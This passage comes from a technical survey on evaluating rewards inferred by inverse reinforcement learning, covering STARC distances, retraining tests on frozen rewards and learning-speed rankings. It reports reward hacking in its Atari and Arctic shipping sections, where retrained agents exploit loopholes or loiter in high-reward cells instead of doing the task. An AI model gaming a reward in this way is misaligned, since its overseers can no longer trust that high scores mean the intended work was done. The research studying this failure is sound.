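Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances, the Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, with stronger guarantees. One of their canonical forms starts from any fixed policy π and uses its values as the potential:

canon(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The average is over the next states S′ that action a leads to from s, so it never uses an impossible transition. It removes S′-redistribution (moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action) as well as shaping. The remaining steps are to divide each canonical reward by its size and measure how far apart the results are.

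If π is "always go right", the values under A are the potential that produced B, so the canonical form of A is B. Rewards B and C are already in canonical form, because an agent that always goes right collects no reward under either. If we measure size and distance by Euclidean length, the distance between A and B is 0, even if B is given as a table, and the distance between A and C is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2.

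Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for every distance in the family. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of π under the two rewards. For any policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. This covers a learner that is still improving as well as one that has finished. Take one agent that presses left five times in cell 1 and then walks out, and another that walks to cell 4 and paces between cells 4 and 3 forever. Under C the second does better, with −3.84 against −4.10. A learner that moved from the first behaviour to the second would be making progress on C while its return under A fell from 0.43 to 0, when the most it could get from cell 1 is 0.729. A bound that compares only optimal policies misses this loss, because A and C have the same optimal policy.

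A lower bound of the same form also holds, so a large distance guarantees that some such pair of policies has a large regret. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. EPIC and DARD lack this property. For example, Skalse and colleagues describe a three-state cycle in which two rewards are 0 for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, yet their DARD distance is positive. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

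The experiments compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built as above, with a random policy as π. Changing the measures of size and distance raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

### Grouping candidates without a true reward

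All of these checks measure the distance to a known true reward, but an investigator who knew that reward would not need IRL. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest grouping candidates by their distances from one another instead.

Grouping works because these distances obey the triangle inequality. If two candidates are within 0.01 of each other, their distances from the unknown true reward differ by at most 0.01, so they are about equally accurate and training on one of them is enough. The distances are also fast to compute. For 25 comparisons in a simple task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

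Gleave and colleagues add that a larger group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a tie-breaking rule. For example, ten algorithms that all prefer the reward with the largest margin over alternative policies will tend to agree whether or not the demonstrator has that reward.

Duplicates are harder to identify when the distances are estimates. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward in Reacher with a randomly shaped copy. The correct distance is 0, but they estimated it as 0.90, compared with 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only push the estimate up. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a fixed cut-off near zero would have treated the copy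 as a new candidate. An investigator can calibrate the cut-off by randomly shaping one of the candidates and estimating the copy's distance from the original.

The choice of distance depends on the test that follows. STARC merges rewards that are interchangeable under one set of dynamics. In the slippery corridor, where the last step succeeds four times out of five, STARC merges a reward of 1 for reaching the exit with a reward of 4 for slipping, because both give an expected reward of 0.8. If the floor changes so that the step succeeds half the time, the expected rewards become 0.5 and 2. Candidates that STARC has merged should therefore be separated again, or compared under the new dynamics, before a transfer test.

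### Racing the canonical forms

Shaping affects learning speed, so ranking the original candidates by speed partly ranks them by their shaping. A natural fix is to convert every candidate to canonical form before comparing learning speeds.

This makes A and B the same reward, so a learner trained on one should do exactly as well, on average, as a learner trained on the other. Any difference in the number of steps is due to chance in exploration and shrinks as the investigator adds runs. Comparing the learners therefore cannot show whether the demonstrator is seeking a bonus at the exit or avoiding small losses along the way.

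The test can still favour one candidate over another when the two are not equivalent, as with A and C. If the STARC form uses the demonstrator's own policy as π, and that policy is optimal under a candidate, the canonical reward is 0 for every action the demonstrator takes and zero or negative for every other action. Every candidate that explains the behaviour therefore becomes a rule that penalises departures from what the demonstrator did. The winner depends on the size of the penalties, which is the only difference between these rules.

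Canonicalisation also does much of the calculation that the learner would otherwise have to do. Reward A is zero until the learner finds the exit, but its canonical form penalises each wrong step immediately because the values are already built into it. Under either canonical A or canonical C, a Q-learner whose table starts at zero needs to try each left step only once before going right has the higher value in the table. If it chooses only by which entry is larger, it learns equally fast under both. A learner with noisy estimates usually takes longer to detect a small penalty than a large one, so the size of the penalties affects how fast it learns.

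Those sizes depend on how the investigator standardises the rewards. STARC allows more than one measure of size. Dividing by Euclidean length makes C's penalty in cell 1 about twice A's, while dividing by the range of returns makes the two equal there:

| Penalty for going left | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical A, divided by Euclidean length | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
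| Canonical C, divided by Euclidean length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Canonical A, divided by range of returns from cell 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Canonical C, divided by range of returns from cell 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the rewards are normalized by Euclidean length, a learner whose speed is limited by the smallest penalty should finish sooner on C. If they are normalized by the range of returns, A's penalties are at least as large as C's in every cell, and the learner should finish sooner on A. The demonstrator behaves the same way in both cases.

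Changing π also changes the result for the race. With a random policy, canonical A gives a reward between 0.03 and 0.29 for each step right and a penalty of the same size for the step left from that cell. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) construct another canonical form, which picks the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares in each shaping class. It uses only allowed transitions, but the result depends on the weights, which they note somebody has to choose.

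If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, those mistakes are better evidence about reward sizes than a race is. An investigator can use a behavioural model to predict the error rates under each candidate and compare them with the recorded rates, without needing a second learner.

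## Training a new learner from scratch on each candidate

After removing the duplicates, the investigator freezes each remaining candidate and trains a second learner on it from random parameters for a fixed number of steps. The investigator repeats each run with several random seeds and scores the resulting policies.

Most methods for inferring a reward already train an agent along the way, but that agent can behave well even if training on the final reward alone could not have produced the behaviour. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls this agent the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the data for fitting the reward, and calls a new agent trained from scratch the relearner. The sampler trains on a long sequence of rewards, which change as new data come in, while the relearner trains only on the final one. McKinney and colleagues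 argue that a method whose final reward cannot train a relearner is at most a way of learning a policy.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, describe a full protocol for testing rewards inferred from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The map has hexagonal cells about 7 km wide, and at each step the agent stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. A new agent trains on the frozen reward for 200 rounds of 64 simulated voyages. Its score is the share of held-out voyages on which it reaches the destination within 512 steps, averaged over the last 40 rounds. An agent that picks valid moves at random reaches 8.9 per cent of destinations, so the trained agent has to score higher than that to show that it learned anything from the reward.

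Chance affects such a test both when the method infers the reward and when the new agent trains on it. New agents trained on one reward model in the Arctic study reached 35 per cent of destinations on average. But the standard deviation over three seeds was 24 percentage points, and with one seed the agent did about as badly as random moves, so a single run would not have been enough to judge the method.

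### Three ways to score the learner

In a benchmark, the experimenter wrote the true reward, and the learner is usually scored by the return it collects under that reward. This score shows whether the candidate is good for teaching the task, but not whether it predicts what this particular demonstrator does.

Suppose A is the true reward of the corridor demonstrator that goes right nine times out of ten. Starting in cell 1, the demonstrator collects 0.67 on average. A Q-learner trained to completion on A always goes right and collects 0.73. As a prediction of the demonstrator, however, the learner's policy is wrong on one move in ten, and it gives each of those moves a probability of zero.

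Without a known true reward, the investigator has to compare the learner with the demonstrator directly, by their actions in each state or by how often they visit each state. These two measures can disagree, because a small error rate per action can add up to a very different route. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared a linear reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness and distance to the destination, with two rewards from adversarial IRL. They scored each reward by how well the model predicted single moves, how far routes planned with the reward strayed from the real ones, and how often a retrained agent reached the destination.

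| Reward | Log-likelihood per move (higher is better) | Greatest gap between planned and real route | Retrained agents that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.76 | 46 km | 17.5% |
| Adversarial, same for all ships | −1.49 | 947 km | 59.1% |
| Adversarial, adjusted to each ship | −1.62 | 1,030 km | 59.2% |

The linear reward is worst at predicting moves and at retraining, but its routes are by far the most realistic. In six example voyages, they follow the right corridor but never stop at the destination. The retrained agents do arrive, but by less direct routes than the ships took. Arrival is thus a fairly lenient score, and a user who wanted to predict the ships' tracks would choose a different reward from one who wanted an agent that gets to port.

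The comparison is stricter if the learner starts in places the demonstrations did not cover. Suppose the investigator has only seen an optimal demonstrator leave from cell 3, and a candidate reward is A plus 0.1 for pressing left in cell 1. The candidate passes if the learner starts in cell 3, because the learner walks straight out as the demonstrator did. But it fails if the learner starts in cell 1, because the learner then presses left forever, which is worth 1 in total, instead of walking out, which is worth only 0.729.

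To score a candidate reward by how well it predicts the demonstrator's behavior, the investigator holds back some of the demonstrator's runs from unusual starting points and trains learners on the candidate from a range of starting states. Averaging the learners' policies gives a probability for every action in every state, and the score measures how well these probabilities predict the held-back runs. This score is the most relevant one for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator will do next, but published retraining tests use it least, since most of them come from researchers who want a reward that teaches a task.

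### Rewards that train one agent but not the next

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a forerunner of the test on nine video games. They fitted a reward model to comparisons between short clips of play while training an agent on that model, and used demonstrations to help the agent learn. In most experiments, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

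Agents trained from scratch on a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with the model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents had found loopholes that kept raising the reward model's total while the game score collapsed, a failure known as reward hacking. During joint training, the annotator sees such tricks as soon as they become common and marks them down, but a frozen model no longer receives these corrections.

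Ibarz and colleagues covered this check in half a page, while McKinney and colleagues built a study around it and looked for factors that reduce or worsen the failures. Both groups inferred rewards from comparisons rather than demonstrations, so their results apply to IRL by analogy. In McKinney and colleagues' study, simulated annotators with Boltzmann errors compared pairs of short behaviour segments.

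Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a cost for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds, but the sampler's total training budget varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each budget, they inferred ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs per budget.

Larger budgets produced better samplers but worse relearners, so choosing rewards by the performance of the agents trained alongside them would have selected the worst ones for retraining. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this is due to the segments used in the comparisons. With a budget of 8 million steps, the sampler soon runs well, so most segments show good running, whereas with 1 million steps they cover the whole range from bad to good. A reward fitted to mostly good running may be accurate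 for good runners but give poor guidance to a beginner that still falls over. The effect did not carry over to a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarding corner, where longer training raised the EPIC distance from the true reward after 400,000 steps but did not make the relearners worse.

The cause is clearer in their two-room grid, which has 20 by 20 cells and a wall across the middle with a gap two cells wide. The true reward favours staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stay there, so the data contain little about the outer room, and a neural network can assign almost any reward to the outer cells. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a return near zero. In the cases that did worse, the network had given some outer cell a higher reward than any inner cell.

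McKinney and colleagues then fitted five networks to resampled versions of the data and averaged their outputs. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. Averaging helps because the five networks rarely make the same error in the same cell, so the other networks' outputs pull down a spuriously high reward from one of them.

In the grid experiments, McKinney and colleagues computed the noisily optimal policy for each frozen reward directly. The relearner did not explore, so the failures must come from the rewards. The HalfCheetah relearners did have to explore, so the cause of their failures is less certain. The study covers only simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help with larger problems.

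### Why adversarial rewards can fail to retrain

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found similar failures in rewards inferred from demonstrations. They studied adversarial imitation, in which a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and its output serves as the learner's reward. In formal terms, the two play a game:

min over π, max over f of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ]

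Here π_E is the expert's policy, π is the learner's, and J is the expected return under the reward f. The discriminator chooses the reward that maximizes the expert's return minus the learner's, and the learner updates its policy to reduce that difference.

Classical IRL algorithms train the learner to completion on every new f, so each round includes something close to a retraining test. Modern versions save experience by alternating one small step on f with one on π. The learner never has to acquire the whole behaviour from any single reward, and f only has to correct the mistakes the current learner still makes.

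Suppose the learner in the corridor already goes right in cells 1 to 3 but sometimes turns back in cell 4. A reward of −1 for pressing left in cell 4, and 0 for everything else, distinguishes it from the expert, and training on that reward corrects its last mistake. But a new learner trained on the same reward can move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever without penalty. Once the original learner matches the expert exactly, J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) is zero for every f, so every reward scores the same in the game.

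*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a paper on a method for imitating recorded motion, provides some direct evidence that the discriminator drifts. Its experiments trained a policy for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating it and continued training the discriminator. The discriminator's predictions remained unstable even though the policy no longer changed. The reward that an investigator freezes may therefore depend on when training happens to stop.

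Sapora and colleagues tested retraining on simulated walking and hopping robots, using 100 expert trajectories per task and scoring agents by the true reward. They retrained the agents in the same environment where they had recorded the expert. With rewards from the standard method, agents in the four-legged Ant task ended with a negative return. Agents in the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid tasks stopped improving well below the expert's performance.

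The repairs all give the discriminator more experience of the behaviour that a beginner will show:

- A buffer keeps the trajectories of all past learners, and the discriminator trains on the whole history. It is then less likely to forget how to correct early mistakes.
- Five discriminators train on data from five separate learners, and the reward is their average. This widens the range of states with useful feedback and dampens the errors of any one network.
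- Random resets occasionally replace a learner with an untrained one. They become rarer as training goes on, so the learners can still reach expert performance.

Agents retrained on the repaired rewards did substantially better, but they learned slowly in Walker and Ant, so Sapora and colleagues added an evolved shaping term to speed up learning. To see which repair mattered most, they measured the correlation between inferred and true rewards in Ant over the states the learner visited. The figures below are for five learners.

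| Method | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 0.14 |
| Standard method with buffer | 0.43 |
| Standard method with resets | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.67 |
| All repairs except the buffer | 0.57 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.25 |

Resets account for most of the gain. This fits the explanation, because after a reset the discriminator is trained against an untrained learner, and the retraining test also starts with one. Correlation is a rough measure, since equivalent rewards can correlate weakly, as A and B do in the corridor. The returns of the retrained agents are better evidence that the repairs work.

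### Replications since 2024

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed, human-written reward. They then repeated McKinney and colleagues' test by training new policies, with new seeds, on the corrected rewards. The tasks were simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose monitoring, with three seeds each. Retraining gave near-optimal returns on all three tasks.

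Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained for more steps than they had used while learning the correction. The pandemic policy improved further, but the glucose policy deteriorated. They recommend retraining for the same number of steps as in reward learning. This is reasonable advice for getting a working policy, but it makes the result harder to use as evidence of what the reward encodes, because a behaviour that appears only if training stops in time depends partly on the stopping point.

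The linear reward in the Arctic study shows the same pattern more strongly. The share of voyages on which the new agent arrived rose to 38.5 per cent, then fell to 17.5 per cent as the agent learned that staying in high-reward cells yielded more reward than arriving. Stopping at the peak would have produced a score more than twice the final one, so it is worth training for longer than seems necessary and reporting the whole curve.

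With the adversarial rewards, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found the reverse of McKinney and colleagues' result. The agent trained jointly with the ship-specific reward reached only 4.2 per cent of destinations, but fresh agents trained on the same reward, once frozen, reached 59.2 per cent. The original agent's performance can therefore overstate or understate how well a reward trains new agents. Even a frozen discriminator from standard adversarial imitation led new agents to 61.7 per cent of destinations, so the failure that Sapora and colleagues found does not always occur. The Arctic agents' inputs included the distance and bearing to the destination, which may have helped the discriminator give sensible guidance in unfamiliar places. The study also scored arrival, not the quality of the route.

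Retraining has become a main evaluation for some new methods. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses it for maze navigation and a simulated kitchen, and *IR³* (2026) applies it to language models. For two more complex manipulation tasks, however, the loop-free study checks only whether the reward separates good recorded runs from bad ones. This check is weaker because no learner optimises the reward, so loopholes like those in the Atari games cannot appear.

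### What a pass means

A pass shows that the candidate reward is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Every reward in the ambiguity class passes in the demonstrator's own environment, so a pass there is no evidence that the demonstrator has this reward rather than another in the class, however many seeds the investigator runs.

Passing the test still has some value, because an IRL method can return a reward outside the class. With the loitering ships, the Atari loopholes and the two-room grid, the method had fitted its data but the reward favoured some other behaviour. Retraining can reveal these faults because the new learner searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that is not in the data.

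### What a failure means

When the learner does not reproduce the behaviour, the reward or the learner may be at fault. The investigator can often tell which by scoring the demonstrator's own runs with the candidate reward.

If the learner collects less reward than the demonstrator under the candidate, it has not found the best behaviour available, so the run is not evidence against the candidate. If it collects more while behaving differently, as happened in the Atari games, the candidate gives a higher total for some behaviour other than the demonstrator's. If the totals are equal but the behaviour differs, the candidate gives several behaviours the same total, as the zero reward does.

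This comparison assumes the demonstrator is optimal. The demonstrator that goes right nine times out of ten collects less than the learner even under its true reward, so the comparison would count against a correct reward. Comparing predicted with recorded error rates is the safer check for such a demonstrator.

A learner is especially likely to fail when the true reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. An agent that moves at random from cell 1 of the five-cell corridor needs 20 steps on average to reach the exit. In a 101-cell corridor, it needs 10,100. A Q-learner trained there on reward A for 1,000 steps will almost never reach the exit, so its table stays at zero and it fails.

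With reward C, if the same learner always takes the action with the higher entry, it reaches the exit within 300 steps because it presses left at most once in each cell. An investigator who rejected every candidate that failed within the budget would discard A, even if A were the demonstrator's actual reward, and keep C, which describes the demonstrator's behaviour.

The scale of the reward can cause a similar false rejection. In the Arctic study, the model with the erratic retraining results produced rewards that had grown into the thousands in magnitude. Adding a shaping term raised the average share of arrivals from 35 to 43 per cent, although results varied too much between seeds to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that the reward contained a usable signal but was poorly scaled. McKinney and colleagues normalise their rewards because a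 learning rate that suits small rewards may not suit large ones.

In a small environment, the investigator can avoid the exploration problem by computing the best policy for each candidate directly, as McKinney and colleagues did in their grids. In a larger one, it helps to start some training runs close to the goal, or to try a second learning algorithm before rejecting a candidate. On benchmarks, the investigator can also train the same learner on the true reward as a control. If the learner fails there too, its failure on the candidates is only weak evidence against them.

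Demonstrations would also solve the exploration problem. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye from comparisons alone, and that adding demonstrations helped them begin to make progress. But a second learner that sees the demonstrations can copy them, and may then pass the test regardless of the reward.

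## Ranking candidates by how fast the learner learns

The retraining test cannot distinguish between candidates in the same ambiguity class, so the speed test ranks them by how much experience the second learner needs with each. In the corridor, this ranking puts reward A last even if A is the demonstrator's actual reward, for a reason that also applies to other environments.

### Measuring speed

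Let m(t) be the share of states in which the learner, after t steps of training, prefers the same action as the demonstrator. One measure of speed is the time to a given match, which is the smallest t after which m stays at or above a chosen threshold. Another is the area under the learning curve, which adds up the match over a budget of N steps:

area = m(1) + m(2) + … + m(N)

The two measures can give different rankings. Suppose one learner gets three of the four cells right immediately but needs 100 steps to get the last, while another gets none right for 50 steps and then gets all four. The second reaches full agreement sooner, but the first has the larger area over 100 steps (75 versus 50). The time to a match is also undefined for a run that never reaches one, so an average over runs can be misleading unless the investigator reports how many failed.

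Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, use a version of the area. They count the time steps at which the learner's preferred action in its current state matches the target policy's. They avoid the usual measure, total reward collected, because a reward function that gives higher rewards everywhere does not necessarily teach the behaviour better. Multiplying reward A by 100 multiplies the total by 100, but a Q-learner that starts from zero and picks the larger entry still makes the same choices.

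### The corridor in sweeps

Chance affects how soon a learner finds the exit. To set that aside, we can use Q-value iteration, which recalculates every entry in the table once per sweep, using the table from the previous sweep:

Q_new(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q_old(s′, a′)

The number of sweeps shows how many rounds of calculation the learner needs before its table favours the demonstrator's action everywhere. Starting from zero, reward A gives the following entries, with right before left:

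| After sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 0.81 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 1 / 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.729 / 0 | 0.81 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.729 | 1 / 0.81 |

The reward at the exit affects one more cell with each sweep, so the action "right" has the higher entry in every cell only after the fourth sweep.

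With reward B, the learner needs one sweep. The entries then equal B's rewards, which are 0 for right and negative for left. Further sweeps change nothing, because the best entry in every cell is 0. With reward C, the learner also needs one sweep, after which the entries are 0 for right and −1 for left in every cell. Ranking by area gives the same order. Over four sweeps, B and C score the maximum of 4, while A scores 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5. In a corridor with 100 cells before the exit, the learner would need 100 sweeps with A and still only one with the corresponding versions of B and C.

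B and C tie here, but if the learner sees its rewards with random noise, the order is C, B, A, whichever of the three the demonstrator actually has. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting B's smallest penalty, 0.0729, takes roughly 190 times as many observations as detecting C's penalty of 1.

### Why the fastest reward restates the solution

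B is fast because its potential is the set of optimal values under A, so anyone who can write B down has already solved the corridor. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, state the general result. Shaping any reward by its own optimal values V* turns it into the advantage of each action:

r′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − max over a′ of Q*(s, a′)

A learner can therefore tell from the next reward alone that it has made a mistake. Zou and colleagues conclude that this is the most efficient reward shaping possible for working out which actions deserve credit.

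The result holds for every reward, so it also limits what the investigator can learn about goals from a speed ranking. If only the demonstrator's actions are optimal under a reward, shaping that reward with its own optimal values lets the learner learn the behaviour in one sweep. If the investigator represents each goal by its fastest version, all the goals that explain the behaviour tie. If he uses the versions that an IRL algorithm happened to return, the ranking partly measures how much of the solution the algorithm built into each.

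A candidate can be just as fast without encoding a goal. The log-policy reward restates the demonstrator's policy and gives every state a value of zero, so value iteration with the smoothed maximum produces the exact policy after one sweep if it starts from state values of zero. No candidate can be faster by this measure, because the initial zeros rank all actions equally until the first sweep. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a reward such as C, which gives 0 for that action and −1 for any other, works equally well.

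This construction works for any policy. Suppose someone labels each cell on a map "left" or "right" by tossing a coin, then builds a machine that follows the map. The machine has no destination, but a learner that receives a reward of 0 for following the map and −1 for departing from it learns the machine's behaviour in one sweep. A perfect speed score is therefore not evidence that a system has a goal.

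Banning rewards that depend on actions does not solve the problem, because a reward that depends only on the cell the agent enters can still encode the whole route. Suppose the rewards for entering cells 1 to 5 are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. From every cell, going right gives a higher reward than going left, so one sweep is again enough.

Ranking B above A is a fairly harmless error. The two rewards rank all policies alike, so they lead to the same predictions in this corridor and the same conclusions about which outcomes are better for the agent. They differ only in when the agent receives reward. Engineers make such changes deliberately when they shape rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes classical shaping as an extra signal that can speed up learning while the original objective remains the standard for judging the result.

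Ranking C above A is a worse error than ranking B above A, because C leaves out the exit. Suppose someone offers to carry the agent from cell 1 straight to the exit in a single step. Under A, this raises the agent's total from 0.729 to 1. Under C, the agent collects 0 whether it walks or is carried, so the offer is worth nothing. An agent following C would also stop heading for the exit if someone swapped the two buttons. The speed score doesn't distinguish between the two errors, since B and C both take one sweep.

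### The ranking depends on where the learner starts

The comparison so far assumed a table that starts at zero. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that adding shaping to a reward has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its table's initial values.

Take two learners. One trains on the shaped reward and starts with the table Q₀(s, a). The other trains on the original reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that at some point their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), and that both now experience the same step from s to s′. The first learner compares its old entry with the shaped reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives an error of

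r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

For the second learner, the potential is in the table and not in the reward, and the error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners then change their entry by the same amount, so their tables still differ by Φ(s). By induction, this holds throughout training.

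Φ(s) also raises every entry in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Two learners with the same history therefore choose their next action with the same probabilities, as long as their rule for choosing depends only on those differences. Wiewiora notes that this is true of almost all the rules in use, including always taking the action with the largest entry, sometimes taking a random action instead, and choosing actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their entries.

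Training on B from zero is thus the same process as training on A from a table that already contains A's optimal values, so the speed test compares an uninformed learner with one that starts with those values. The investigator can also reverse the result by changing the initial values. The table below gives the number of sweeps before right has the higher entry in every cell, with the exit's value fixed at 0.

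| Starting entries in cells 1 to 4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 everywhere | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| A's optimal values (0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Minus A's optimal values | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When the starting values are 1, the learner is slow under B because the true value of every cell is 0. It overestimates all four cells, and staying in the corridor looks better than leaving until that overestimate has shrunk. None of these starting tables slows the learner under C, because C's penalty for pressing left is too large for them to offset. Changing the starting values can therefore put A ahead of B, but it doesn't put A ahead of C in any of these rows.

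A learner that has to explore is even more sensitive to its starting values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained Q-learners on a 25-by-25 grid and shaped the reward with the optimal values, which in theory give the best guidance. Learners whose values started at zero converged quickly, although their performance took longer to settle. Those whose values started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

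They explain the failures by the first update. If all entries start at the same value Q₀, trying an action raises its entry when the reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is smaller. In the corridor, a starting value of −1 puts this threshold at −0.1. B's reward for pressing left in cell 1 is −0.0729, so the first press raises the entry from −1 to about −0.986 with a learning rate of 0.5. Left now has a higher value than right, which is still at −1. Unless the learner sometimes explores, it keeps pressing left forever.

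This equivalence also explains why step penalties tend to teach faster than a reward at the goal. Sowerby and colleagues report that Koenig and Simmons (1993) analyzed Q-learners whose value estimates start at zero. With a reward only at the goal, the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for each step, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

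In the corridor, a penalty of 1 for every step that does not reach the exit equals ten times reward A, plus shaping with a potential of 10 in every cell before the exit. Training on that penalty with initial values of zero is therefore equivalent to training on A with initial values of 1. No cell is worth more than 1 under A, so trying a move tends to lower its estimated value, and the learner switches to moves it has not tried yet. Training on A with initial values of zero does not drive this search, so learning can be much slower even though the goal is the same.

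The ranking can also change with the type of learner. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work showing that shaping has no direct effect on the efficiency of learners that occasionally explore at random, and that the important factor for them is how optimistic their starting values are compared with the potential. It also cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of the environment. Researchers who train neural networks have less control over the starting values, because they cannot simply set the network's initial estimate for each state.

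### Rewards designed for fast learning

In research on reward design, the designer already knows the desired behaviour and looks for the reward that teaches it fastest. This literature mostly suggests that the fastest reward tends not to be the natural statement of the goal, which is evidence against the speed test.

Sowerby and colleagues used a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which an agent that sometimes slips has to reach a goal without falling into lava. They generated about 10 million random reward functions, each assigning every state a number between −1 and 1. Around 5,000 of these made the target policy optimal. Q-learners trained on them for 10,000 steps differed widely in how often they preferred the correct action, although all these rewards would eventually produce the same behaviour.

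Two properties of a reward helped to predict how fast a learner would learn from it. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and a large gap makes the best action easier to recognise. The subjective discount is the lowest value to which the designer could reduce the real discount factor before the optimal policy changed. When it is low, a learner can find the best action without looking far ahead.

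Both properties favour C in the corridor. The smallest action gap is 1 for C and 0.0729 for both A and B, since shaping does not change the gap. Sowerby and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.01 when they design rewards. With that requirement, the subjective discount is about 0.24 for A and 0 for B and C.

They then used linear programming to find rewards with a large action gap for a chosen subjective discount. For the lava grid, the textbook's rewards are −0.04 for each step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The program returned −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Learners trained on these rewards made 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for learners trained on the textbook's.

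The designed reward, which is learned faster, implies different preferences from the textbook's rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, wandering forever is worth −0.8 under the textbook's rewards. Reaching the goal is 1.8 better than wandering and falling into the lava is 0.2 worse, so relative to wandering, the lava is a ninth as bad as the goal is good. Under the designed reward, wandering is worth −0.446, and the lava is a little more than half as bad as the goal is good. If the demonstrator had the textbook's rewards, a speed test between these two candidates would favor the designed reward and so exaggerate the demonstrator's aversion to lava.

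More frequent rewards do not always speed up learning. On a chain of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state. Rewarding each subgoal equally made learning slower than having no subgoals, while rewards that increased towards the end made it much faster. A reward with a different value in every state also did badly if its action gap was close to zero. If a demonstrator's true reward valued all subgoals equally, ranking candidates by learning speed would therefore place it below a reward that ignores the subgoals.

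*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes the reward given to a learner from the designer's measure of success, called fitness. For a given learner and set of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over the learner's lifetime, and it may differ from fitness itself.

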